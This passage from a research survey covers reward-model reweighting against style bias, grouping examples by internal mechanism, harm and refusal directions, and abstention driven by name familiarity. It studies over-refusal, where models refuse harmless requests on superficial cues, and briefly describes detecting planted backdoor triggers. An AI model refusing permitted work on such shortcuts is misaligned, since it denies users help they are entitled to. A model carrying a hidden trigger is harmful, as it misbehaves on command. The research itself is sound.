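To test the explanation, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the other weights unchanged, and trained five more models. Accuracy on harmless requests is again in percent.

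| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Reweighted | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 |
| Reweighted, with the 2,112 pairs restored | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.8 |

Restoring under 3% of the pairs recovered 30.8 of the 44.1 points lost on Easy, or about 70%. This recovery is unlikely to come from a weaker intervention overall, because the gain on the Hard split across all prompts stayed about the same, at 14.6 points compared with 14.2. However, Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by restoring an equally large set of other low-weight pairs.

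### What the pairs taught

The reward model's preference for answering harmless requests evidently depended heavily on a small group of pairs from one source. Both "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer an answer to a refusal" fit every one of these pairs. Results from the restored models indicate that the reward model learned more than a preference for length from them. The other weights still counteracted that preference, yet the restored models chose the helpful answer 87.7% of the time when the styles matched and 92.8% of the time when the refusal had the richer style.

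These pairs may still have taught the model a different shortcut. Their WildGuard prompts are often long role-plays, while the test prompts are short, plain questions, so the model can't have relied only on the wording of the prompts. But the refusals are similar in both, typically starting with a phrase such as "I cannot provide". The model could have learned to give such phrases a low reward unless the prompt is clearly harmful, without learning much about what makes a request harmless. Adding refusals with unfamiliar wording to the test would help show whether it did.

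It is also unclear how much the preference for answering depends on these pairs. The reweighting reduced their influence but also reversed some of their labels, and reversing labels can change behavior more than removing pairs does, as in Goodfire's experiments with OLMo 2. Training on the original data without the 2,112 pairs would show whether other pairs, or Gemma's earlier training as a chat model, are enough to produce the preference.

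### A more specific target

Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to choose a better target. They replaced the three properties with fifteen, one for each combination of split and prompt type, and aimed to close the gap between Easy and Hard within each type. This time accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points on Easy. Overall, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard, fell by 5.6 on Easy, and rose by 1.7 on average.

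However, the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as before, and 18% of the weights were negative. One possible reason is that patterning reduced the weight of the pairs from Magpie Ultra, which supplied 30% of the total. An untuned base model wrote the rejected answers in these pairs, and many contain stray markup or turn into nonsense. Learning to reject such answers is useful, and the pairs' susceptibilities suggest that they lower most of the fifteen losses. But they tend to help more on Easy than on Hard, and a target that concerns only the gap between two scores can remove useful data for that reason.

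In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce the same bias with less compute and no retraining. They generated 500 answers with and without Markdown and looked for SAE features that were consistently more active when the formatting was present. Switching off ten of these features while the reward model scores an answer raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six models, and by 10.3 in the best case. Unlike patterning, this method doesn't show which training pairs are responsible for the bias.

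Training on more and better data can help much more than either method. Wang and colleagues reproduce figures in which a newer Skywork model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard. But a high Hard score doesn't rule out overcorrection, since three of the five models in which Fein and colleagues found length effects belong to this newer series.

### How far the method can be trusted

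Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another training run. That is a lot of compute to remove a bias researchers already knew about, although they can reuse the measurements for any number of targets.

The intervention was also far too large for the theory to guarantee its effect. The calculated weights corresponded to changes about as large as the losses themselves, much like the impossible prediction of 0.53 in the three-model example. Wang and colleagues say that the susceptibilities give the intervention's direction, but that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding. Swapping labels adds another distortion, because a swapped pair pushes the model in the same direction as a negative weight would, but e^f times as strongly, where f is the reward of the originally chosen answer minus that of the rejected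 one. For a pair with a difference of 3, the push is about 20 times too strong. Smaller steps, with new measurements after each, would stay closer to the theory. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) shows how to define susceptibilities for data that already differ from the original training set, but every additional step would multiply the computation required.

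Another weakness is that RM-Bench was both the target and the main test. The researchers calculated the weights from losses on the same comparisons they later used to measure success, so the 14.2-point gain may overstate the improvement on new prompts. RewardBench 2 is a partial check, because they didn't use it to calculate the weights, but they did consult it when choosing the targets. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of automated shortcut detection, also found a shortcut in RewardBench 2's safety section, where an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the preferred answer. A separate set of comparisons in which style conflicts with quality would be a stronger test, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses two such sets in addition to RM-Bench.

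The weights carried over to other models in the Gemma 2 family. The first set, reused without new measurements, raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and by 13.6 in the 27-billion one. In Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. The weak result for Llama suggests that a pair's effect also depends on what the model learned before, since weights that only identified which pairs teach a preference for style should work for any model trained on those pairs. A list of responsible pairs from one model may therefore not hold for another.

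## Sorting examples by the mechanism that handles them

Wang and colleagues found the 2,112 pairs that mattered for their reward model by searching for refusal phrases, which worked because the pairs shared those phrases. But a model may handle examples in the same way even if they share no wording or topic. A hundred refusals may come from one internal mechanism or from five. If a shortcut causes only twenty of them, an average over all hundred may hide it. Mechanism grouping is meant to separate those twenty from the rest by looking inside the model.

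### Ten refusals from two mechanisms

Suppose a model refuses ten harmful requests, all of which contain the phrase "without anyone noticing". It refuses whenever an internal score is above 4. The score has two parts, one that responds to harm and one that responds to the phrase.

| Requests | Harm part | Phrase part | Score | Score without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 (refuses) |
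| 7 to 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 (answers) |
| Average of all ten | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

All ten requests have the same total score, and neither the score nor the reply distinguishes them. Without the phrase, the model still refuses six of them but not the other four. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that harm matters more than the phrase and that the refusals don't depend on it.

Deleting the phrase from each request reveals the split, but only a developer who already suspects the phrase would try it. Sorting thousands of refusals into a few groups lets the developer try many different edits on a few requests from each.

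If the model still refuses a request without the phrase, that doesn't prove it ignores the phrase. When the phrase and the rest of the request each contribute 6 points, either one alone is enough for a refusal.

### When two examples share a mechanism

Two examples share a mechanism if the same parts of the network, working in the same way, produce the model's answers to both. Researchers test this with circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behavior by themselves. If two examples share a mechanism, the circuit for one should also reproduce the model's answer to the other.

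Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure this with a score called faithfulness. Let m be the network's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. The researchers measure m in the full model, in the circuit alone, and in a network with every connection disabled. They disable a connection by replacing its activity with activity from a different prompt. Then

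faithfulness = [ m(circuit) − m(disabled) ] / [ m(full) − m(disabled) ]

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference, and 0 means that it does no better than the disabled network. In the invented example, m is the refusal score, and the disabled network scores zero. The harm part has a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.88, on requests 1 to 6 but only 0.25 on the other four. The phrase part has a faithfulness of 0.13 on requests 1 to 6 and 0.75 on the other four, so each part accounts for most of the preference in only one group.

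A circuit with both parts would score 1 on all ten requests, so faithfulness can be high on a whole dataset even when there is more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B by mixing addition problems with a memory task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Each circuit consisted of the 5% of connections that contributed most.

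| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, but it is mostly two mechanisms combined. Just 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, while 15% appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the boxes circuit.

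A single task can also involve several mechanisms. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. For example, a circuit from Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, though most people would consider these the same task. "Refusing a harmful request" is a much broader category, so it would be surprising if one mechanism handled all of it.

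### Grouping by gradient

These comparisons started from variants the researchers had written. Finding groups that nobody defined in advance requires a measure of how similarly the model handles two examples. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares their gradients. If two predictions rely on the same module, their gradients should be similar in that module's weights and close to zero elsewhere.

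Michaud and colleagues' algorithm computes the gradient for each predicted token, scales all gradients to the same length, and measures the angle between every pair. Spectral clustering then divides the tokens into groups, with strong similarities within groups and weak ones between them. They applied the algorithm to 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter Pythia model had predicted correctly with a probability of at least 90%, and set the number of clusters to 400.

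Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence, where the correct tokens were different numbers. The researchers checked the clusters mainly by reading them. They also compared the cluster sizes with their theory of how models learn skills. The sizes fell with rank at an exponent of −1.24, and the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this was a weak test. The method puts every token in exactly one cluster, as if each prediction relied on a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic.

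*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) drops that assumption by writing each example's gradient as a sum of a few components from a set of 500, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Using 5,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Gemma 3 4B, Rosser found that only 43 of the 500 components were even modestly coherent (the gradients of their top examples had an average cosine similarity above 0.1). The clearest ones represented types of task, such as grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Rosser calls two of the components "refusal", but they represent replies like "Please provide the input" to incomplete instructions and are unrelated to harm. Rosser also tested some components by changing the model's weights along them. For one of the "refusal" components, this cut such replies from 50% to zero, which is better evidence of a real mechanism than reading the examples.

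*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) shows mathematically that when training refusals all begin with the same token, their gradients concentrate around one direction, whatever the requests were about. Clustering by gradient might therefore group all refusals that begin with "I cannot", even if different mechanisms produced them. The paper also conjectures that these concentrated gradients contribute to the refusal direction.

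### Grouping by when the model learns

If two examples rely on the same skill, the model should get better at both when it acquires that skill. An ordinary loss curve can hide this, because one prediction may depend on several skills. To add two three-digit numbers, for instance, a model has to add digits and sometimes carry a 1. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating such skills.

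The method first collects directions in weight space along which the loss curves sharply at different points in training. For each example x and direction b, it then estimates how much the loss changed between two saved versions of the model because the weights moved along b:

change in loss ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ) + second-order correction

Here Δθ is the change in the weights. If the loss on x has a slope of −2 along b and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, the loss falls by about 0.2. Adding up these changes gives one curve per example for each direction. The last step is to cluster the curves for each direction separately, so an example can belong to several groups.

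Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model trained to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which digits required a carry. Carries made up at most 51.4% of any cluster when they clustered ordinary loss curves, but 97.3% of the purest cluster when they used POLCA. The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, which clusters along many directions and so has more chances to produce a pure cluster. POLCA also discards examples whose loss rises along a direction, which on average removes nearly half the examples.

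In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, most of the clusters were based on grammar. One direction distinguished noun phrases that rename the preceding noun from similar-looking phrases in lists. The researchers had no known answers to check against, so they labeled the clusters using parts of speech and the examples nearest each cluster's center.

An analysis of refusals needs to separate examples that look alike but depend on different mechanisms, and POLCA does this. However, it requires many saved versions of a model. In the addition experiment, the researchers took measurements every 20 training steps, which they acknowledge may be too resource-intensive for large models.

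### Grouping by the components involved

Rai and colleagues group examples by which of the model's connections each one depends on. For each example, they estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. They compress this information to 20 numbers per example and use k-means to divide the examples into a chosen number of clusters. They then look for a separate circuit for each cluster.

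On a mixture of two tasks, GPT-2 Small's examples formed seven clusters, each containing examples from only one task. Separating variants of the same task was a harder test. In the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked for the other, 87% to 100% of the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

The researchers also checked whether circuits from different clusters accounted for different variants. The circuits clearly did in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups showed such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. So the method seems to detect sharp differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones. Rai and colleagues also made these within-task tests easier by setting the number of clusters to the number of variants, and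 nobody knows the corresponding number for refusals.

### Grouping by susceptibility

Susceptibilities estimate how extra weight on an example would shift a property of models near the trained one, and they can also describe a single component. *Structural Inference* calculated them for each of the 16 attention heads in a 3-million-parameter model, which gave every token in the data 16 numbers. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative number suggests that the head favors the token in that context, and a positive number suggests that the head works against the token. The sign is useful because a component can accompany a behavior while working against it, as Li and colleagues found in their parentheses models.

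The study then looked for the combinations of heads that best explained the differences between tokens. This separated the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from heads that handle common short phrases. The study also compared the susceptibilities with each token's loss and with the change in loss after disabling a head. The correlations were very small, so the susceptibilities weren't just a restatement of those simpler measurements.

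*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looked for clusters in the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. It linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If 8 of a group's 100 links lead outside, its conductance is 0.08. The search starts from one token, follows links at random with frequent returns to the start, and collects the tokens it visits most.

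It found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same symbol, such as a period in a decimal number and a period after a mathematical statement. Others join different words with the same function, such as "thus" and "therefore". Gordon and colleagues explain this with a theorem that two tokens have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the data.

Half of the clusters matched SAE features from the larger Pythia-70M. The unmatched half is hard to interpret because both the model and the method were different. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of one small model.

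The clusters depend on how the researchers prepared the data. In the 3-million-parameter model, a single pattern common to nearly all tokens explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. Gordon and colleagues subtract such a common pattern before clustering. This is reasonable because the pattern is of little use for telling tokens apart, but the clusters are then based only on the remaining variation.

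Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, apply a related measure to a security problem. They test whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs across many models near the trained one. For two examples with losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂,

Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) ≈ ∇ℓ₁ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ₂

This method compares gradients, as Michaud and colleagues' does, but the matrix Σ emphasizes directions in which the weights can change without much effect on how the model handles the trusted inputs. Keenan and colleagues used it to detect backdoors, which are planted triggers that make a model misbehave. In language models, it ranked an input with a trigger as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time.

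A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody planted, so a similar test might work for refusals. The trusted inputs could be requests the model still refuses after a cue is removed, and the method would flag refusals whose loss doesn't vary with the loss on the trusted ones. Natural cues may be harder to detect, because a refusal can depend partly on a cue and partly on harm, while a trigger usually determines the output by itself.

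### Separate directions for harm and refusal

The best-known division within safety behavior comes from studying activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that chat models add after the request. They located the clusters formed by harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, then checked where the model's mistakes fell relative to those clusters.

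| Type of mistake | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

The model's activations at the end of a request reflect whether the request is harmful, and its activations a few tokens later reflect whether it is about to refuse. Subtracting the cluster averages gives a harm direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

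These results suggest that models often refuse harmless requests without representing them as harmful, which would mean that not every refusal comes from recognizing harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't show whether a model has lost its representation of harm or has stopped acting on it. More or better safety data might help in the first case, while the second calls for repairing the link between the representation and the refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) supports the second explanation for over-refusal, since the harmless prompts that models refused were close to other prompts for the same task and not to refused harmful ones.

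Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

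The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's assessment of harm. The second is weaker, because "No" is also a word of refusal. When a commenter on their LessWrong summary of the study questioned whether such a reply counts as refusing, Zhao and colleagues answered that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce words that mean refusal. If so, it would favor "No" even if it had also changed the model's assessment of harm. Swapping the two words, so that "No" meant harmful, would remove this ambiguity.

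*HARC* (2026) found the separation in five model families, but its size varied with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. This is compatible with the harm signal feeding into refusal, which *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found in two of its four models.

The harm direction may itself rest on superficial cues, so a refusal that follows from it can still be a shortcut. *False Sense of Security* (2025) studied probes trained to recognize malicious requests from activations and found that they mostly relied on trigger words and the form of the instructions. In one set of four tests, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% on data cleaned to control for these cues. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs,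 an instruction's last token explained its position along the harm direction.

### Whether the groups depend on the measure

With any of these methods, a different measure can give different groups, as research on refusal shows. The eleven refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed act like one mechanism when added to the activations, but not when erased. In Gemma 2 9B, erasing any single direction stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals, but erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal stopped 81.1%. Grouping the directions by angle gave two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

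*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also argues for two mechanisms in Gemma 2 9B, because disabling two sets of refusal features had different effects at different layers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports one dominant direction for refusals based on safety and on missing knowledge. But what was learned from safety refusals transferred better to knowledge refusals than the other way around, much like the circuits that transferred only one way.

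*C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared the components behind refusals in five categories of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, selecting the top 20% for each category. The average overlap between two categories, measured as the components in both sets divided by those in either, was 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for random selection. The paper takes this as evidence of one largely shared mechanism. However, a high overlap doesn't guarantee that two circuits are interchangeable. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 when circuits transferred both ways and 0.55 when they transferred only one way, though these figures aren't directly comparable with those in *C-ΔΘ* because they measure overlap between connections in much smaller circuits.

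These findings can all be true, because several mechanisms for recognizing a bad request could feed into one mechanism for declining it. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, which fits this explanation. If so, the number of mechanisms a measure finds depends on which part of the network it covers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs show which features are active but not which mechanisms are, so they don't settle the question either.

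A grouping of the ten refusals is useful to a developer if it predicts which requests the model will still refuse when the phrase is removed, even if there is no single correct number of groups. The developer can test the grouping on new requests by comparing its predictions with those from random groups. If two measures disagree, the developer should use the one that predicts better for that cue, though it may do worse for another.

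### How far this reaches safety behavior

No study that clusters examples by gradients, learning time, components or susceptibilities has shown that it can separate safety refusals based on a cue from those based on harm. Most of these studies used models with fewer than 100 million parameters or tasks such as addition. Goodfire's clusters in OLMo 2 included refusals, but they grouped prompts by how training changed the answers. Feng and colleagues looked for one removable set of components in each guard, so their result doesn't show whether all the mistaken verdicts had the same origin. Studies of refusal directions use larger models, usually with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But they tend to start from categories people chose, such as types of harm, and could easily miss a split that cuts across those categories.

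Rai and colleagues' method already runs on an 8-billion-parameter model and could be tested directly with existing materials. XSTest's contrast pairs could supply the alternative prompts the method needs, and the probability of a refusal phrase could replace the probability of a right answer. A researcher could fine-tune a model on refusals with a planted cue that is strongly associated with refusal in some topics but not in others, then remove the cue to find out which refusals depend on it. The method would pass the test if its clusters separated those refusals from the rest without being given the cue or the number of groups.

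## Admissions of ignorance and the familiarity of a name

Chat models also decline to answer harmless questions when they don't know the answer, instead of hallucinating, which means giving a fluent but false answer. But a model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name, whether or not it knows the answer. Models usually know little about people who rarely appear in their training text, so this shortcut is right most of the time. It fails when a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous person, or for a fact the model has learned about an obscure person.

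### How models learn to abstain

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual way to train a model to admit ignorance. Developers find out which questions the model can answer correctly, then fine-tune it to answer those and decline the rest.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such data. They sampled 12 answers from Llama 2 7B to each question in a trivia set, and counted a question as unfamiliar if enough of the answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model. They trained the first to give the correct answer to every question, and the second to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones. The third had the same number of "I don't know" labels as the second, assigned without regard to familiarity. As new questions became less familiar, the first version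 gave more false answers and the second abstained more. The third abstained at about the same rate regardless of familiarity, so the choice of questions to label matters as well as the number of labels.

Kang and colleagues argue that a model can't easily learn the right answer to a question about which it has no useful associations, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of reply such questions usually get. The same applies to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it abstained. If p is the probability of being right, answering scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so when abstaining scores 0, it is the better choice whenever p is below 60%.

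In this experiment, a question is "unfamiliar" if the model tends to get it wrong, whatever name it contains. The model needs some sign of this before it answers, and the experiment doesn't identify that sign.

Other recipes choose the labels by the type of question. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, assigns "I don't know" to questions whose answers depend on a particular source or date, such as a product's calories or a current statistic. A model could learn from these labels to abstain on certain topics, whether or not it has the answer.

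Abstention training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that could draw on retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. With a method called Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The reported figures imply that it declined about 63% of the answerable questions the original model had failed to answer correctly, and 50% of those the original had answered correctly. Its abstentions were therefore only weakly related to what the original model could answer.

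### Why the data seldom separate ignorance from unfamiliarity

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 3 8B for facts about thousands of subjects and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. The model was right 5% of the time for the least popular group and 52% of the time for the most popular. If a developer labeled the questions the model got wrong with "I don't know" and the rest with their answers, many familiar names would be paired with "I don't know", but very few obscure names would be paired with an answer. The rule "abstain if the name is obscure" would match the label for 95% of the questions about the least popular group.

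Many tests have the same weakness because they use invented names. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) evaluates refusals with UnknownBench, which uses made-up concepts for the unanswerable questions in two of its three parts. *HalluLens* (2025) creates names of animals, plants and medicines by mixing parts of existing ones. No model can know anything about these things, so one that abstains at every unfamiliar word would do well. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a model's behavior with nonexistent concepts predicts its behavior with rare real ones. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, so invented names alone can't explain its finding that training for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

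### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

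They then searched for SAE features that were active on one group and not the other. A feature's score for known entities was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. For example, a feature that was active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown players would score 70 points for players. To find a feature that worked across all four types of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score among the types and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for unknown entities.

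In the 2-billion-parameter model, the known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Many people would recognize "Michael Joordan" as a typo and could still answer a question about Michael Jordan, so the unknown-entity feature may respond more to how a name is written than to what the model could recall about the person.

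Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether these features affect how often the chat version of the model declines to answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case led it to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

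The added signal was about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so these results show that the features can control abstention, but not how much they normally affect it. A second test gives better evidence of their normal influence. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to the unknown-entity direction, abstention fell sharply.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to abstain. The signal for an unfamiliar name therefore existed before fine-tuning, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed it. The signal also affects recall, since strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name in certain heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

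Fine-tuning can thus produce honest-looking behavior by attaching a reply to a pattern the model learned in pretraining. The fine-tuning examples teach the model to say "I don't know" when the pattern is present, but the pretraining text determines which names produce that pattern. Data attribution that covers only the fine-tuning examples could therefore correctly identify the ones that taught the reply without explaining why the model gives it for one name and not another.

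Models may also represent uncertainty about a specific answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that helped distinguish correct answers from mistakes before the model answered. Given one correct answer and one mistake, it ranked them in the right order 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of this signal could still reflect familiarity, because mistakes are more common with obscure names.

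### A default reply that familiarity switches off

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, seems to decline to answer by default. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologized and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Anthropic researchers traced the start of this reply back through the model's features and found a group of "can't answer" features that became active for any question in the chat format. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

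The default appears to come from fine-tuning, because it depends on the chat format. Without that format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

The researchers checked this account by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model produce words that suggest uncertainty. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the corresponding change worked for a famous player in Gemma 2. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the identified features are probably only part of the mechanism.

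This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too. This is a single example, but it shows that recognizing a name can contribute to a false answer by switching off the model's admission of ignorance.

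### Familiarity without abstention

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied newer models using the names of real Polish people and cities and invented names of similar length. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe applied before the answer ranked a real name above an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Only Gemma 4 12B ever abstained. The other three never did in 1,600 answers each, so a model can contain a signal of familiarity without using it to decide whether to answer.

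Gemma 4's abstentions didn't closely follow its knowledge either. It declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. A judge model rated it as usually right about only 13 of the 149 real people and cities it answered about. Even if all 13 were cities, it must have given wrong answers about most of the 60 cities in the test. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, so the type of question may also be a cue for abstaining.

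Familiarity still had a strong effect within one type. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction from the activations for known and unfamiliar athletes and added it at one layer. Shifting well-known athletes toward "unfamiliar" raised Gemma 4's abstention rate from 24% to 100%, and shifting unfamiliar ones toward "familiar" lowered it from 73% to 0%. Random directions of the same size only damaged the text. Brzezinka computed and tested the direction on the same athletes, so the effect may be somewhat smaller for new names.

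Spelling may also help distinguish real names from invented ones. A classifier given only the letters ranked real names above invented ones 79% of the time, not far below the probes' rate. But *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study of Polish models, avoided invented spellings by comparing famous people and places with obscure real ones. Its measure of familiarity ranked the famous ones higher at least 97% of the time, so odd spelling can't explain the whole signal.

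### Famous names and unknown facts

Two kinds of question can show whether a model tracks its knowledge or the name. They are the middle rows of this table.

| Name | Fact | A model that tracks its knowledge | A model that tracks the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | known | answers | answers |
| Familiar | not known | abstains | answers (falsely) |
| Obscure | known | answers | abstains (needlessly) |
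| Obscure | not known | abstains | abstains |

Cheang and colleagues came close to testing the second row. They divided a model's false answers into two kinds by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject, and unassociated otherwise. One associated error was the answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name. Associated errors mostly concerned popular subjects, while unassociated errors were most common with obscure ones.

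The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. In a test on 200 new questions of each kind, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. A model that had learned to recognize false answers should decline questions that had led to associated errors much more often than those it had answered correctly. The two rates are practically the same, as one would expect if the model had learned to react to weak associations with the name.

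Training on the harder cases helped little. A model trained to decline 1,000 questions with associated errors declined only 33% of new ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between associated errors and correct answers inside the model, which leaves it no common pattern to learn. If so, adding a kind of example that the training data lacks won't help when the model has no usable signal to tell those examples from others.

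An associated error is more like a false belief than a gap in knowledge, though. Someone who believes that Obama was born in Chicago has no reason to say "I don't know". Questions about famous subjects where the model is guessing would be a better test of the second row. The same data include such questions, since 34% of the answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors. If the fine-tuned model declined these questions less often than similar ones about obscure subjects, familiarity would be suppressing abstention even where the model had nothing to recall.

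### Obscure names and known facts

Tests of the third row are hard to find. They are also harder to design, because every text that teaches a fact about an obscure person makes the name more familiar. One solution is to invent people and mention them all equally often in additional pretraining text. The text would give a birthplace but no employer for a randomly chosen half of them, and an employer but no birthplace for the rest. A researcher would then use unrelated questions to train the model to abstain, and ask it for both facts about every invented person.

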